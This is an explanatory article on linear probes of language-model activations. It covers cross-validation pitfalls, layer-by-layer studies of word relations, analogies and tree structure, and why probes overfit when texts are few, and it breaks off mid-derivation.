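# Linear probes for abstract semantic structure: what their accuracy shows, and how small datasets mislead

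## What a linear probe is and how its accuracy is measured

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a neural network's internal activity to find out whether that activity carries information about some property of the input. Training the probe does not change the network. For example, to test whether a language model's internal activity indicates that a sentence is about food, a researcher runs a few hundred sentences through the model, records the numbers it computes internally, and trains a classifier to predict "food" or "not food" from those numbers. If the classifier also does well on sentences outside its training data, the numbers contain information correlated with whether a sentence is about food.

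Researchers also use linear probes to study properties more abstract than topic, such as whether two things are related or whether an analogy holds. Datasets for these properties often contain only tens or hundreds of texts, while the activity recorded for each text consists of thousands of numbers. Having so few texts relative to the amount of activity recorded for each makes a probe's accuracy harder to interpret than it looks.

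Belinkov's (2021) critical review *Probing Classifiers* traces the method to two 2015 studies that trained classifiers on word embeddings, the fixed vectors that represent words. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) put a linear classifier on every layer of several image networks and compared these "probes" to thermometers placed at many points. In ResNet-50, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes, the probe on the raw pixels misclassified 99 per cent of the images. The error rate fell almost continuously with depth, to 94 per cent after the first block of layers and 31 per cent after the last.

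Each layer computes only from the one before it, so a later layer cannot hold more information about the picture than an earlier one. According to Alain and Bengio, the network gradually rearranges the information until a linear classifier can use it. A probe therefore measures how accessible a property is to a linear readout rather than how much information is present. Layers can make a property more accessible even without training. In a small network for handwritten digits, for example, the probes' error fell from 8 to 2 per cent across the layers before the network was trained.

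### Tokens, layers and activations

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. As *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes, the model looks up a vector (an ordered list of numbers) for each token and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention block gathers information from the current and earlier positions and adds it to the token's vector. A feed-forward block then transforms the vector at that position alone and adds the result. This running sum is called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model turns the final token's vector into probabilities for the next token.

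Here, an activation is the vector that a layer produces for one token. Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model from Meta, has 28 layers, each of which produces a vector of 3,072 numbers per token, according to *Single-Position Intervention Fails* (2026). A text of five tokens therefore yields 140 vectors, but a probe normally takes only one as input. The researcher picks a layer, or fits a separate probe for every layer, and then reduces the tokens' vectors at that layer to one.

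Probes commonly read the vector of the last token. Attention in these models draws only on the current and earlier positions, so only the last position has access to the whole text (*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, 2026). The main alternative, mean pooling, averages the vectors of all tokens. Which works better depends on the property being probed. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) compared the two in three models of 8 to 12 billion parameters, using a score on which 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For the truth of an answer, the last token scored 0.957 to 0.969, and averaging lowered the score by 0.007 to 0.016. For the sentiment of a review, averaging raised the score by 0.006 to 0.015, though none of these gains was statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. Averaging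 may do no harm there because sentiment runs through the whole review. *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations* (2026) found that averaging gave linear classifiers no advantage in detecting rhetorical questions.

When probing for a relation between two words, it makes sense to use the vector from the second word or later. In "a church and an organ", the model has not yet processed "organ" when it reaches "church", so the vector at "church" cannot reflect how the two are related. Averaging the vectors across positions would include such vectors.

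### A running example: 60 word pairs

In *Emergent effects of scaling on the functional hierarchies within large language models*, Bogdan (2025) used 60 word pairs, such as "church" and "organ", whose relatedness people had rated on a four-point scale. Bogdan put the pairs into very short texts ("A church and organ"), ran them through Llama-3.2-3B and trained probes on the activations of each layer.

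Suppose we simplify this dataset by labeling the 30 highest-rated pairs "related" and the other 30 "unrelated", with one text per pair and one vector per text. The data for any one layer are then a table of 60 rows and 3,072 columns, plus 60 labels, which gives about 51 dimensions for every example.

### How the probe decides

For two classes, the probe's whole rule fits on one line:

prediction = sign(w · h + b)

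Here h is the activation, w is a list of weights with one entry per dimension, and b is a single number. The product w · h is the sum of the entries of h, each multiplied by its weight. The probe predicts "related" if the score w · h + b is positive and "unrelated" if it is negative. For example, with two dimensions instead of 3,072, a probe with w = (1, −1) and b = −0.5 gives the activation h = (2, 1) a score of 2 − 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, so it predicts "related". The points with a score of zero form a flat boundary, which is a line in two dimensions and a hyperplane in more. The weights set the boundary's tilt, and b sets its position. For a property with several possible values, such as which noun is the subject of a sentence, the probe has one set of weights per value. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) gives this general form as Wh + b.

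Training a probe means choosing w and b from labelled texts, which can be done in several ways. Logistic regression turns the score into a probability and picks the weights under which the training labels are most probable. A linear support vector machine (SVM) picks the boundary with the widest margin, meaning the greatest distance to the nearest training examples, and its usual form allows some examples to violate the margin, with a penalty. Ridge regression, used as a classifier, codes the labels as +1 and −1 and picks the weights that minimize the squared error between the scores and these labels, plus a penalty on large weights. The difference of class means is computed directly, by subtracting one class's average activation from the other's, and is used as w. If b puts the boundary halfway between the two averages, this probe assigns each text to the class whose average is nearer.

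The penalty in ridge regression is an instance of regularisation, which means adding a cost for large weights to whatever the recipe already minimises. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) writes the logistic version as

−(1/N) Σ log p(yᵢ | sᵢ) + α‖w‖²

The first part is small when the probe gives high probability to the correct label yᵢ of each of the N sentences sᵢ. The second part, the penalty, is the sum of the squared weights multiplied by a strength α that the researcher sets. A larger α keeps the weights smaller, which limits how much small chance variations in the training activations can change the score. In the 60-pair example, with 3,072 weights and 60 labels, infinitely many choices of w fit the training data perfectly, and the penalty selects among them. For geometric reasons, such perfect fits exist for almost any labels. *Support Vector Machines*,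 a guide in the manual for the Python library scikit-learn, calls regularisation crucial when dimensions far outnumber examples.

The choice of fitting method often makes little difference to a probe's accuracy. scikit-learn's *Linear Models* notes that logistic regression, SVMs and penalised least squares can reach similar cross-validated scores. Sadeghi and Becker point out that when a small dataset has separable classes and fewer examples than dimensions, logistic regression tends towards the SVM's widest-margin direction as its penalty vanishes. The difference of means differs from these methods because it uses only the two class averages. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) explains that logistic regression optimises the classification over all training examples and can separate the classes better where the averages are a poor guide.

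A more flexible classifier would usually fit even better, but it might compute the property from simpler information in the activations. Its success would then reflect the probe more than the network. Using a linear probe reduces this risk but does not eliminate it.

### Accuracy and AUC

Accuracy is the share of texts that the probe classifies correctly. Training accuracy is measured on the texts used to fit w and b, and test accuracy on texts that were not used. Only test accuracy is of interest here, because a probe can overfit, which means fitting accidental patterns in the training examples that do not hold for other texts. To introduce overfitting, scikit-learn's *Cross-validation* describes a classifier that repeats the labels it has seen, and so gets a perfect training score but predicts nothing useful about new data. In the 60-pair example, a probe with a weak penalty will reach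 100 per cent training accuracy whether or not the model represents relatedness.

A probe's test accuracy needs to be compared with a baseline. The weakest baseline is nominal chance, the accuracy expected from random guessing, which is 50 per cent for two balanced classes. A property is linearly decodable if a linear probe predicts it more accurately than a stated baseline on unseen examples.

Many studies instead report AUC (the area under the ROC curve, sometimes written AUROC), which is calculated from the scores rather than the yes-or-no predictions. AUC is the fraction of all combinations of one related and one unrelated pair in which the related pair has the higher score. The example has 30 × 30 = 900 combinations, so if the related pair scores higher in 720 of them, the AUC is 0.8. Guessing gives 0.5. Adding 10 to every score could make the probe call everything "related", with an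 accuracy of 50 per cent, but the AUC would stay the same because the order of the scores would not change. AUC measures how well the direction w ranks related pairs above unrelated ones, while accuracy also depends on b.

### Cross-validation

The simplest way to get a test accuracy is to hold out part of the data, say 12 of the 60 texts, and train on the remaining 48. But then each test text is worth more than eight percentage points, and the result hangs on which 12 the researcher happened to hold out. K-fold cross-validation puts every text to use. With K = 5 it goes like this:

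1. Divide the 60 texts at random into five folds of 12. Stratified folds keep the classes in proportion, here six related and six unrelated pairs in each.
2. Set the first fold aside and train a probe on the other 48 texts.
3. Let this probe predict the 12 labels in the first fold, and note its accuracy.
4. Do the same for each of the other folds, training a new probe from scratch every time.
5. Average the five accuracies.

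Each text is used for testing exactly once, with a probe that did not train on it. The average accuracy is taken over five slightly different probes, so it estimates the accuracy of the training procedure, not of one particular w. With only 60 texts, this estimate is still noisy.

The test accuracy is reliable only if the probe is built without any information from the test fold. Letting such information in is called leakage. Any rescaling of the activations has to use averages from the 48 training texts alone. Settings such as the strength α also have to be chosen without the test fold, because a researcher who tries ten values and keeps the one with the best test accuracy has used the test labels. Nested cross-validation avoids this by choosing the settings with a second round of folds inside each training portion. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) uses five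 outer and five inner folds to train a classifier that combines the probes of all layers.

Splitting related texts between the training data and the test fold can inflate a probe's accuracy. Bogdan wrote each word pair in both orders, which turns 60 pairs into 120 texts. If "church and organ" is in the training data and "organ and church" is in the test fold, a probe can classify the second correctly from those two words, without a general signal of relatedness. Grouped folds prevent this by keeping all texts built from the same item on the same side of the split.

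### Abstract structure

"Abstract structure" here means properties that depend on how the parts of a text relate to each other. One example is "the second pair stands in the same relation as the first", which no single word can settle. By contrast, one word can be enough to settle whether the text mentions an animal. This meaning of abstract structure matches the usual definition of analogy, which *When Models Know More Than They Say* (McGovern, Craig and colleagues, 2026) gives as similarity based on relations rather than on surface features.

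Bogdan's analogy texts show how a dataset can enforce the distinction. "Like a seed and a tree, an egg and a chicken" is valid. Swapping the last two nouns gives "Like a seed and a tree, a chicken and an egg", which is invalid, although the words are the same. Knowing that the text ends in "egg" doesn't help either, because the dataset also contains the valid "Like a tree and a seed, a chicken and an egg". The 60 word pairs enforce the distinction less strictly. Relatedness is a property of the pair, but if some kinds of word appear mostly in related pairs, a probe can partly predict relatedness from single words.

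### What a high accuracy can mean

Suppose a probe reaches 80 per cent accuracy on the test folds of the 60-pair dataset. Researchers would hope this is because the model represents relatedness and the probe has found it. Even if so, the result would not show whether the model uses that information. Belinkov treats this gap as a main limitation of the method.

A probe could reach the same score by detecting a surface cue, such as rarer words in the unrelated pairs. McGovern and colleagues found a clear case when they ranked passages of Augustine's sermons by how closely they paralleled a given passage in form and meaning. Probes on the activations of a small Llama model scored 0.91 to 0.93, where 1 means that all true parallels rank first. Ranking passages only by their distance from the given passage in the text scored 0.98, because parallel passages tend to be close together. The probes'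 high score is therefore not evidence that the model represents parallelism as such.

High accuracy may also come from memorisation. A probe can easily memorise its training texts, and this also helps it on test texts that share material with them, such as a word that appears in several pairs with the same label. Alain and Bengio warned that probes give meaningless measurements when they overfit because the number of features is not limited. For one large image network, they kept only 1,000 randomly chosen features per layer.

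A probe that classifies nine of 12 test texts correctly may just be lucky. Tossing a coin for each text would get at least nine right about 7% of the time, and probing all 28 layers but reporting only the best one makes a lucky score more likely.

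## Layer-by-layer studies of relations and analogies

Fitting the same probe to every layer of a model gives a curve of accuracy by depth. Researchers usually interpret the peak as the depth at which the property is easiest to read out. Bogdan plotted these curves for features of a single object, relations between two things, and analogies between two relations. If a language model builds up meaning in stages, the curves should peak in that order.

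In Llama-3.2-3B they did. The table lists the experiments, the folds and the layers where the probes did best.

| Property | Data | Folds | Best layers (of 28) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features of one object | 300 objects, 20 features | six plain folds | 2–7 |
| How likely an object is in a scene | 342 object-scene pairs | six folds, grouped by object | about 11 |
| Relatedness of two words | 60 pairs, both orders | not stated | 8–12 |
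| Whether an animal eats a food | plants or meat, with herbivores or carnivores | train on one kind of animal, test on the other | about 10 |
| Validity of an analogy | 50 analogies, several orders | not stated | 10–15 |

The single objects serve as a reference point because one word determines the label. People in an earlier study listed features of each object, such as that an apple is edible, and the model read texts such as "An apple". Each object occurs in only one text per feature, so ordinary cross-validation folds never put the same object in both the training and test sets. The accuracies still need a majority-class baseline, since always answering "no" is usually correct for a rare feature. Accuracy peaked a few layers after the input, fell, and rose again in the last layers, possibly because the model is by then computing its next-word prediction.

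For the object-scene pairs, people had rated how likely they were to find an object in a scene, such as a tractor on a farm or a poker table in a prison. The probe, a ridge regression, predicted the average rating. There are 114 objects, so each occurs in about three pairs, and some objects probably get low ratings almost everywhere. With ungrouped cross-validation folds, the probe could learn an object's usual rating from two of its pairs and apply it to the third. Grouping by object prevents this, although the same scene can still occur in both the training and test data.

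The food experiment has the strictest split. A probe trained on herbivores could learn that plant words mean "yes", a rule that gets every carnivore text wrong. Bogdan therefore standardised the activations with respect to the food, which removes each food's average. If the activation for "A leaf and a deer" were just a leaf vector plus a deer vector, subtracting the leaf average would leave only the deer's part, which would be the same if the food were steak. The probe would then have no information about whether the deer eats the food. Its above-chance accuracy is therefore good evidence that the activations contain something specific to the pair.

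The 60 word pairs are weaker evidence because the paper does not say how they were split into folds. If the 120 texts (each pair in both orders) were split at random into six folds of 20, the reversed version of a test text would be in the training data 84 per cent of the time (100 of the 119 other texts), which could inflate the accuracy. But the peak agrees with those in the object-scene and food experiments, whose folds keep training and test items separate, so leakage probably does not explain why accuracy peaks in layers 8 to 12.

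The gap between relations and analogies is smaller. Using the analogy texts, Bogdan first probed the second word to test whether the first two words belonged together, and found a peak near layer 10. Probes for the whole analogy, applied to the fourth word, peaked about two layers later, a difference Bogdan calls subtle. The two probes differ in which word they use as well as in what they test.

### How far a peak can be trusted

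The layer where probe accuracy peaks depends on the text as well as on the property. Bogdan added about 100 words of identical filler after each short text and probed the last word of the filler. Accuracy at detecting whether the two words at the start were related was still well above chance, but it was now highest in deeper layers. The model had carried information about the relation forward, and this was easiest to read in the late layers, though the relation was no more abstract than before. So a late peak is poor evidence of abstraction unless the texts being compared have the same layout.

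Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a larger model with 80 layers, also lacked the single peak. Relations and analogies both peaked in layers 12 to 16, dipped, and peaked again in layers 25 to 33. The pattern was clearest in what the attention and feed-forward blocks add to the residual stream. Information about texts buried under filler became easier to read during the dip, and was strongest in the residual stream around layer 35. Bogdan speculates that the model might run two hierarchies, one for short fragments and one for the wider context, or might return to its first reading of the words once it has more context. *I have been poking around with LLMs, and I found some results*, a later write-up of the same experiments, reports that the results replicated in Qwen-2.5-72B, which also has 80 layers, but not in DeepSeek-V2.5-236B, a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parts for each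 token.

The larger model did better on the food task and the harder analogies but about equally well on relatedness and object-scene likelihood, so higher accuracy alone does not explain the second peak.

Diera and Scherp (2026), in *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, worked with far more data and put confidence intervals on the peaks. They took 5,000 word pairs from WordNet, a lexical database of English, with 1,000 pairs of each of five kinds:

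- synonyms, such as "happy" and "joyful"
- antonyms, such as "happy" and "sad"
- hypernyms, where the second word is more general, such as "dog" and "animal"
- hyponyms, where the second word is more specific, such as "dog" and "beagle"
- unrelated words, such as "dog" and "table"

They put 80 per cent of the pairs in the training set and 20 per cent in the test set, and no word appeared in both. After this split, they wrote each pair into three neutral sentences, such as "Consider A and B together", so all three were in the same set. This made 15,000 texts. The probe was a five-way logistic regression on the average of each text's token vectors. Guessing would be right 20 per cent of the time.

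| Accuracy at the best layer | Pythia-70M | GPT-2 | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synonyms | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.74 |
| Antonyms | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.98 |
| Hypernyms | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| Hyponyms | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.84 |
| Unrelated | 0.55 | 0.68 | 0.93 |

The 95 per cent intervals extend at most 0.03 either way. Llama's lead over the two smaller models is much too large to be noise, but the intervals for Pythia and GPT-2 overlap on synonyms, antonyms and hypernyms. All five kinds are linearly decodable even in Pythia-70M, which has six layers.

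The peaks, on the other hand, were hard to place. They fell at different depths in different models, in no consistent order, and most of their intervals were wide. Diera and Scherp also calculated a centre of mass, the average layer number weighted by accuracy:

centre of mass = Σ l·aₗ / Σ aₗ

where aₗ is the accuracy at layer l. It came out near the middle of the network for every relation and model, and they conclude that most of the signal sits in the middle layers. But if accuracy were exactly the same at every layer, the centre of mass would also lie in the middle. The curves were in fact rather flat, with the average over all layers only 0.02 to 0.09 below the best layer. I.e. the measure is compatible with a signal spread over the whole network. Averaging over the tokens of a full sentence may have blurred differences that Bogdan could see by reading a single word.

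### How much depends on word order

Reversing a hypernym pair such as "dog, animal" produces a hyponym pair, "animal, dog", and vice versa, so reversed pairs can help check what a probe has learned. Diera and Scherp tested probes on pairs in their original order and then reversed, with the labels changed to match. In Llama, accuracy fell from 0.88 to 0.81 on hypernym pairs and from 0.89 to 0.65 on hyponym pairs. In Pythia, accuracy on hyponym pairs fell from 0.67 to 0.43.

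A probe that ignored word order would give the same answer for both versions of a pair and be right about at most one, so at any given layer its accuracies on the two versions could add up to at most 1. For Llama, they add up to 1.69 for hypernyms and 1.54 for hyponyms, so the probe clearly gets information about order from the activations. For Pythia, they add up to only 1.10 for hyponyms, so most of that probe's success may come from which words occur. For instance, very specific words like "beagle" may be more common in hyponym pairs.

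The wording around the pair also affects accuracy. Averaged over layers and relations, accuracy in Llama was 0.72 on the sentences used in training, 0.47 on a new sentence ("A occurs with B") and 0.55 on the bare pair. The best layers lost much less accuracy, and Diera and Scherp attribute the loss to the probe's calibration rather than to missing information.

### Balanced analogies

Bogdan's analogy dataset goes further because its design removes all the information in single words. AB:CD stands for "A is to B as C is to D". The dataset contains 50 analogies, each in four valid orderings. Swapping the last two words of each ordering gives what Bogdan calls a hard invalid.

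| Valid | Example | Hard invalid | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| AB:CD | seed, tree : egg, chicken | AB:DC | seed, tree : chicken, egg |
| BA:DC | tree, seed : chicken, egg | BA:CD | tree, seed : egg, chicken |
| CD:AB | egg, chicken : seed, tree | CD:BA | egg, chicken : tree, seed |
| DC:BA | chicken, egg : tree, seed | DC:AB | chicken, egg : seed, tree |

If all eight versions are in the data, every word occurs once in every position in both columns. The halves are also balanced. For example, "seed, tree" opens one valid and one invalid text, and closes one of each. The probe therefore can't predict the label from a word, its position, or one half of the text, and needs information that connects the two halves.

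The easy invalid analogies, which swap the second and fourth words ("Like a seed and a chicken, an egg and a tree"), also contain the same individual words as the valid ones. But the words within each half no longer match, because a seed does not turn into a chicken. A probe could therefore classify these analogies by detecting whether two neighbouring words are related.

If the model did not combine words at all, a linear probe trained on complete sets of eight texts could not learn to detect the hard invalids. Each activation would be a sum of four separate contributions, one for each word in its position. Each contribution would occur equally often in both classes, so the two class averages would be identical and the difference of means would be zero. Logistic regression, SVMs and ridge regression would also end up with zero weights, because no other weights would lower their loss. Weights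 picked by hand could classify at most six of the eight texts correctly, by counting the halves that name the younger thing first and accepting only texts where both do. Splitting the eight versions between folds would mean that the contributions no longer occurred equally often in both classes of the training data, which is one more reason for grouped folds.

If a probe succeeds on hard invalids from analogies it has not trained on, the activations must contain information about combinations of words. This is about the most a linear probe can show on its own. *I have been poking around with LLMs, and I found some results* describes invalid versions for each of the four valid orders, as the argument requires, but it does not describe the fold design.

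Even then, the model might not be comparing relations in the way the word "analogy" suggests. The first and third words play the same role in every valid version above (seed and egg, or tree and chicken) and different roles in every hard invalid one. If the model encoded how alike those two words are, the probe could tell valid from hard invalid versions without the model representing "grows into" at all.

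The formal theory of analogy allows this second way of reading. *BERT is to NLP what AlexNet is to CV* (2021) notes that eight of the 24 possible orders of four words preserve an analogy. *A Neural Approach for Detecting Morphological Analogies* (2021) names the rearrangements that preserve it. Bogdan's four valid orders come from swapping the two pairs and reversing the words within both pairs. The other four also swap the middle terms, as in "seed is to egg as tree is to chicken". If a probe trained on the first four orders also worked on the other four, similarity between the first and third words would be a less plausible explanation for its accuracy.

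### Story analogies and shared nouns

Analogies between whole stories are harder to balance, because reordering the words isn't enough to make an invalid one. *The Curious Case of Analogies* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses 360 multiple-choice questions from the dataset built in *StoryAnalogy* (Cheng, Qiu and colleagues, 2023). Each question has a source story, one analogous story and three wrong options. In one question, the source is "Carbonic acid in rainwater breaks down rock. Plants grow in rock." The right answer is "Salty ocean water erodes metal. Corals thrive on metal." One wrong option is about plant roots and acids breaking up rock.

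Lee and colleagues kept the analogous story and the distractor with similar nouns, and dropped the two randomly chosen stories. They paired each source story with each of the remaining two, making 720 texts, and trained probes to distinguish analogous pairs from distractor pairs. They trained a separate linear classifier on the last-token output of each attention head, one of the parallel units that make up an attention block, rather than on the residual stream. They used five-fold cross-validation but do not say whether the two pairs with the same source were kept in the same fold. In Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, accuracy rose through the network and averaged 82.9 per cent in layers 20 to 30. Because this average covers many heads and layers, it is unlikely to be the result of one classifier scoring well by chance. Accuracy was also highest in the middle layers of Gemma-2-9B-it, and somewhat earlier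 in Llama-2-13B-chat.

Lee and colleagues conclude that the model represents analogical structure in a form linearly separable from lexical similarity. I think the design of the questions weakens this conclusion. Cheng and colleagues had people rate each pair of stories from 0 to 3 on how similar their entities were, and again on how similar their relations were. True analogues had to score below 1 on entities and above 2 on relations. The distractor came from a search for stories with similar nouns but less than half of their words in common. Analogies therefore usually have less similar nouns than distractors do, so a probe that detects only how similar the nouns are could score well.

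These distractors mislead a model that answers in words. GPT-3.5 chose the distractor 55.8 per cent of the time and the true analogue 37.1 per cent, which is consistent with a bias towards stories that look alike. A probe has no such bias to begin with and learns from the labels, so if having fewer shared nouns predicts the label "analogy", the probe will learn that cue.

The discarded random stories could help decide between the two readings, because they are not analogous to the source and most would share few nouns with it.

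| Second story | Nouns in common | Answer from noun overlap | Answer from relations |
|---|---|---|---|
| True analogue | few | analogy | analogy |
| Distractor | many | no analogy | no analogy |
| Unrelated story | few | analogy | no analogy |

One could run the existing probe on the unrelated stories without retraining it. If it classifies most of them as analogies, it has learned noun overlap. One could also train a new probe to distinguish analogues from unrelated stories whose nouns are about as similar to the source's as the analogues' nouns are. This would remove the noun cue but leave others. For example, the metal story follows the rock story almost clause by clause, which an unrelated story would rarely do, so the stories would also need to be matched on sentence form.

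Lee and colleagues also compared the stories without training a probe. At each layer, they counted the pairs of tokens, one from each story, that were each other's closest match by cosine similarity. When the model answered correctly, the source had more of these matches with the analogue than with the distractor. Shared nouns can't easily explain this, since they should favour the distractor. But parallel sentences could, and when the model answered incorrectly, the distractor had more matches in most layers.

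McGovern and colleagues got less encouraging results when they tested Llama models on 872 short narratives, each written to illustrate a proverb. They counted two narratives as analogous if they illustrated the same proverb. Both the true analogues and the wrong answers included some narratives that resembled the source on the surface and some that did not. A linear probe scored 0.347 on the ranking measure they also used for Augustine's sermons, where 1 is perfect. Ranking the narratives by the similarity of their vectors scored 0.324, so the probe added very little. This shows that a probe may find little once surface similarity stops predicting the answer. It does not show that the 82.9 per cent in Lee and colleagues' study came from noun overlap, because the model Lee and colleagues reported was larger and the stories and scoring were different.

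### Trees

Assigning words at random also keeps them from revealing the structure. *H-Probes* (Dawes, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) gave models small binary trees and asked for the shortest path from one node to another, sometimes through a third. The nodes were randomly renumbered for each tree, so a node's number doesn't indicate its position. The probes read the activations at the node numbers in the model's final answer.

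They looked for two quantities. Depth is how many steps a node is from the root, and a ridge regression predicted it. Distance is the number of steps between two nodes: two leaves with the same parent are 2 apart, and leaves on opposite sides of a tree with two levels below the root are 4 apart. For distance, the probe learned a matrix B such that

distance(i, j) ≈ ‖B(xᵢ − xⱼ)‖

where xᵢ and xⱼ are the activations at the two nodes. The map B is linear, and it picks out a subspace of two to five dimensions in which straight-line distance approximates distance in the tree.

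To limit overfitting, Dawes and colleagues first reduced the activations to the ten directions along which they varied most, which kept about 90 per cent of the variance in most layers. They trained on half of 1,000 examples and tested on the other half. In the best layer of a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model, the mean squared error for distance was 0.40, a typical error of about 0.6 steps. For a 1.5-billion-parameter model it was 1.23, a typical error of about 1.1 steps. Depth was harder to predict. In the 14-billion model, the best-layer correlation between predicted and true depth was 0.37, or about 14 per cent of the variance. The probes did better than baselines with shuffled nodes.

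Dawes and colleagues also divided the training examples into five non-overlapping subsets, fitted probes on each, and measured the angles between the resulting subspaces and directions. This is a useful check when data are scarce, because a probe that fits chance features of its training examples should find a different direction each time. They found that the subspaces and directions were highly similar. With only ten dimensions, however, some similarity is expected by chance, so the result has to be judged against chance values rather than zero. For two random five-dimensional subspaces, the squared cosines of the angles between them average 0.5, and for two random directions, the absolute value of the cosine is typically about 0.25.

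Stability also doesn't distinguish tree structure from an equally stable cue, such as the positions of the numbers in the answer. On a shortest path, the first and third nodes are always two steps apart, the first and fourth three steps, and so on, so a probe could predict distance from position alone. Shuffling the nodes destroys this link along with the tree structure, so the shuffled baseline does not rule out this explanation. Several other results also fit it. The distance probes did worse on paths that the model got wrong, where neighbours in the answer need not be neighbours in the tree. When Dawes and colleagues tested the probes on deeper trees, distance carried over well, but depth, which has no such fixed link to position, carried over only weakly.

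The paths with a stop at a third node could settle the matter because they sometimes double back, so that the same node occurs twice in the answer, at different positions but with a tree distance of zero. Dawes and colleagues show examples in which the probe places such repeated nodes sensibly, but they picked the examples for their quality. The error on all paths that double back would be more informative. Choosing the layer on separate data would also help, since Dawes and colleagues acknowledge that reporting the best layer for each model may make the results look too good.

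## Geometry: why a probe can fit any labels when texts are few

Dawes and colleagues reduced their activations to ten dimensions before fitting a probe, to limit overfitting. The number of dimensions determines how many different sets of labels a linear probe can fit perfectly. With 60 texts and 3,072 dimensions, a probe can fit every possible set.

### Counting separable labellings

There are 2³ = 8 ways to label three points in a plane with two classes. If the points don't all lie on one line, a straight line can separate the classes in all eight. Four points have 16 possible labellings, and a line can separate the classes in at most 14. If the four points are the corners of a square, the two exceptions give opposite corners the same label and neighbouring corners different labels.

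The function-counting theorem extends this count to any number of points and dimensions. Textbooks usually credit it to a 1965 paper by the information theorist Thomas Cover, although Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, noted that numerous authors had already proved the basic result. For N points in D dimensions, the number of labellings that a hyperplane with a bias term b can separate is

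S(N, D) = 2 · Σ(k=0..D) C(N−1, k)

out of 2^N. Here C(N−1, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from N−1, which is zero if k is larger than N−1. The points must be in general position, which means that no three lie on a line, no four on a plane, and so on up to D + 1 points on a hyperplane.

The proof, which Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, sets out for hyperplanes without a bias term, adds the points one at a time. Take a labelling of N points that some hyperplane separates, and add a new point. If one of the separating hyperplanes passes through the new point, a tiny shift puts the point on either side, so the old labelling leads to two separable new ones. Otherwise it leads to only one. Forcing a hyperplane through a given point uses up one degree of freedom, so the number of labellings that count twice is S(N, D−1). This gives

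S(N+1, D) = S(N, D) + S(N, D−1)

and repeating the step leads to the formula. For four points in a plane, the sum is 8 + 6 = 14.

Dividing S(N, D) by 2^N gives the share of labellings that are separable. This share equals the probability that N−1 tosses of a fair coin produce at most D heads, which makes two cases easy to work out:

- If N ≤ D + 1, there are at most D tosses, so there cannot be more than D heads. Every labelling is separable.
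- If N = 2(D + 1), there are 2D + 1 tosses. Either the heads or the tails number at most D, never both, and the two cases are equally likely. Exactly half of the labellings are separable.

Cover therefore put the capacity of a linear classifier at two random points per adjustable number, counting b as one of the numbers. For 60 texts, there are 59 coin tosses:

| Dimensions | Share of labellings a linear probe can fit perfectly |
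|---|---|
| 59 or more, including 3,072 | all |
| 29 | one half |
| 20 | about 1 per cent |
| 10 | about 1 in 7 million |

The smaller numbers apply if the researcher first reduces the activations to their principal components, the directions along which they vary most, without using the labels. In 3,072 dimensions, perfect training accuracy is no evidence that the labels are related to the activations, because the probe would have reached it with any labels. In 20 dimensions it would be evidence, because a probe could fit random labels perfectly only about 1 per cent of the time.

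Real activations may not be in general position. For example, a probe must give the same prediction for two texts with identical activations. Häberle and Bölcskei (2026) state in *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures* that general position usually fails when data concentrate on low-dimensional structures, and that the capacity then depends on how many dimensions the data span. But activations that vary only a little in most directions still span those directions. A probe with a weak penalty can use large weights to magnify these small differences, so it can usually fit 60 distinct texts perfectly.

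### Which boundary the probe picks

When 60 texts are separable under every labelling, so are 61. The training labels alone therefore do not determine the prediction for a new text. One boundary that fits them perfectly classifies the new text as related, and another that fits equally well classifies it as unrelated. Even in 29 dimensions, if a random labelling of the 60 texts is separable, a new text has a 79 per cent probability of being ambiguous in this way, by Cover's formula S(N, D−1) / S(N, D).

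The prediction thus depends on which boundary the fitting method selects. The SVM selects the one with the widest margin. As its penalty shrinks towards zero, ridge regression approaches the smallest weights that give every training text a score of exactly +1 or −1.

Logistic regression without a penalty has no best weights on separable data. Once a boundary classifies every training text correctly, each time w and b are doubled, every predicted probability moves closer to the correct label and the loss falls. The weights grow without limit, but the direction of w, which sets the boundary's tilt, can still converge.

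Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that it settles on the SVM's direction. They studied gradient descent, which lowers the loss by changing the weights in many small steps. After t steps the weights are

w(t) = ŵ · log t + ρ(t)

where ŵ is the widest-margin solution and the remainder ρ(t) stays bounded for almost all datasets. The reason is that each text's pull on the weights shrinks exponentially as its score moves further onto the correct side. As the weights grow, the texts nearest the boundary account for nearly all of the remaining pull. These are the support vectors, the same texts that determine the SVM's boundary.

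In practice the two methods may still give different boundaries. The distance to the SVM's direction shrinks only like 1/log t, where t is the number of steps, so halving it requires roughly squaring t. The result also assumes a probe without b. If b is added as an extra weight, gradient descent keeps both w and b small, while an ordinary SVM keeps only w small. Soudry and colleagues also found that adaptive variants of gradient descent, such as Adam, can lead to a different direction. Logistic regression with a substantial penalty generally does not find the widest margin.

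Preferring a wide margin is sensible, but it can't add information that the texts lack. The SVM's w and the difference of class means are both weighted sums of training activations. With 60 texts, both therefore lie in a subspace of at most 60 dimensions within the 3,072-dimensional activation space, and the direction that would work best on new texts may lie mostly outside that subspace.

### How accurate a probe can be on new texts

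We can calculate the loss of accuracy when w is the difference of class means. Suppose that the activations of related pairs scatter around a point μ and those of unrelated pairs around −μ, with independent Gaussian noise of variance 1 in each of D dimensions. If μ were known, we could use it as w. A related pair would then score |μ|² on average, with a standard deviation of |μ|, and would be classified correctly with probability Φ(|μ|), where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. For |μ| = 1, this is 84 per cent, and no classifier can do better.

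A probe has to estimate μ from n training texts, half in each class:

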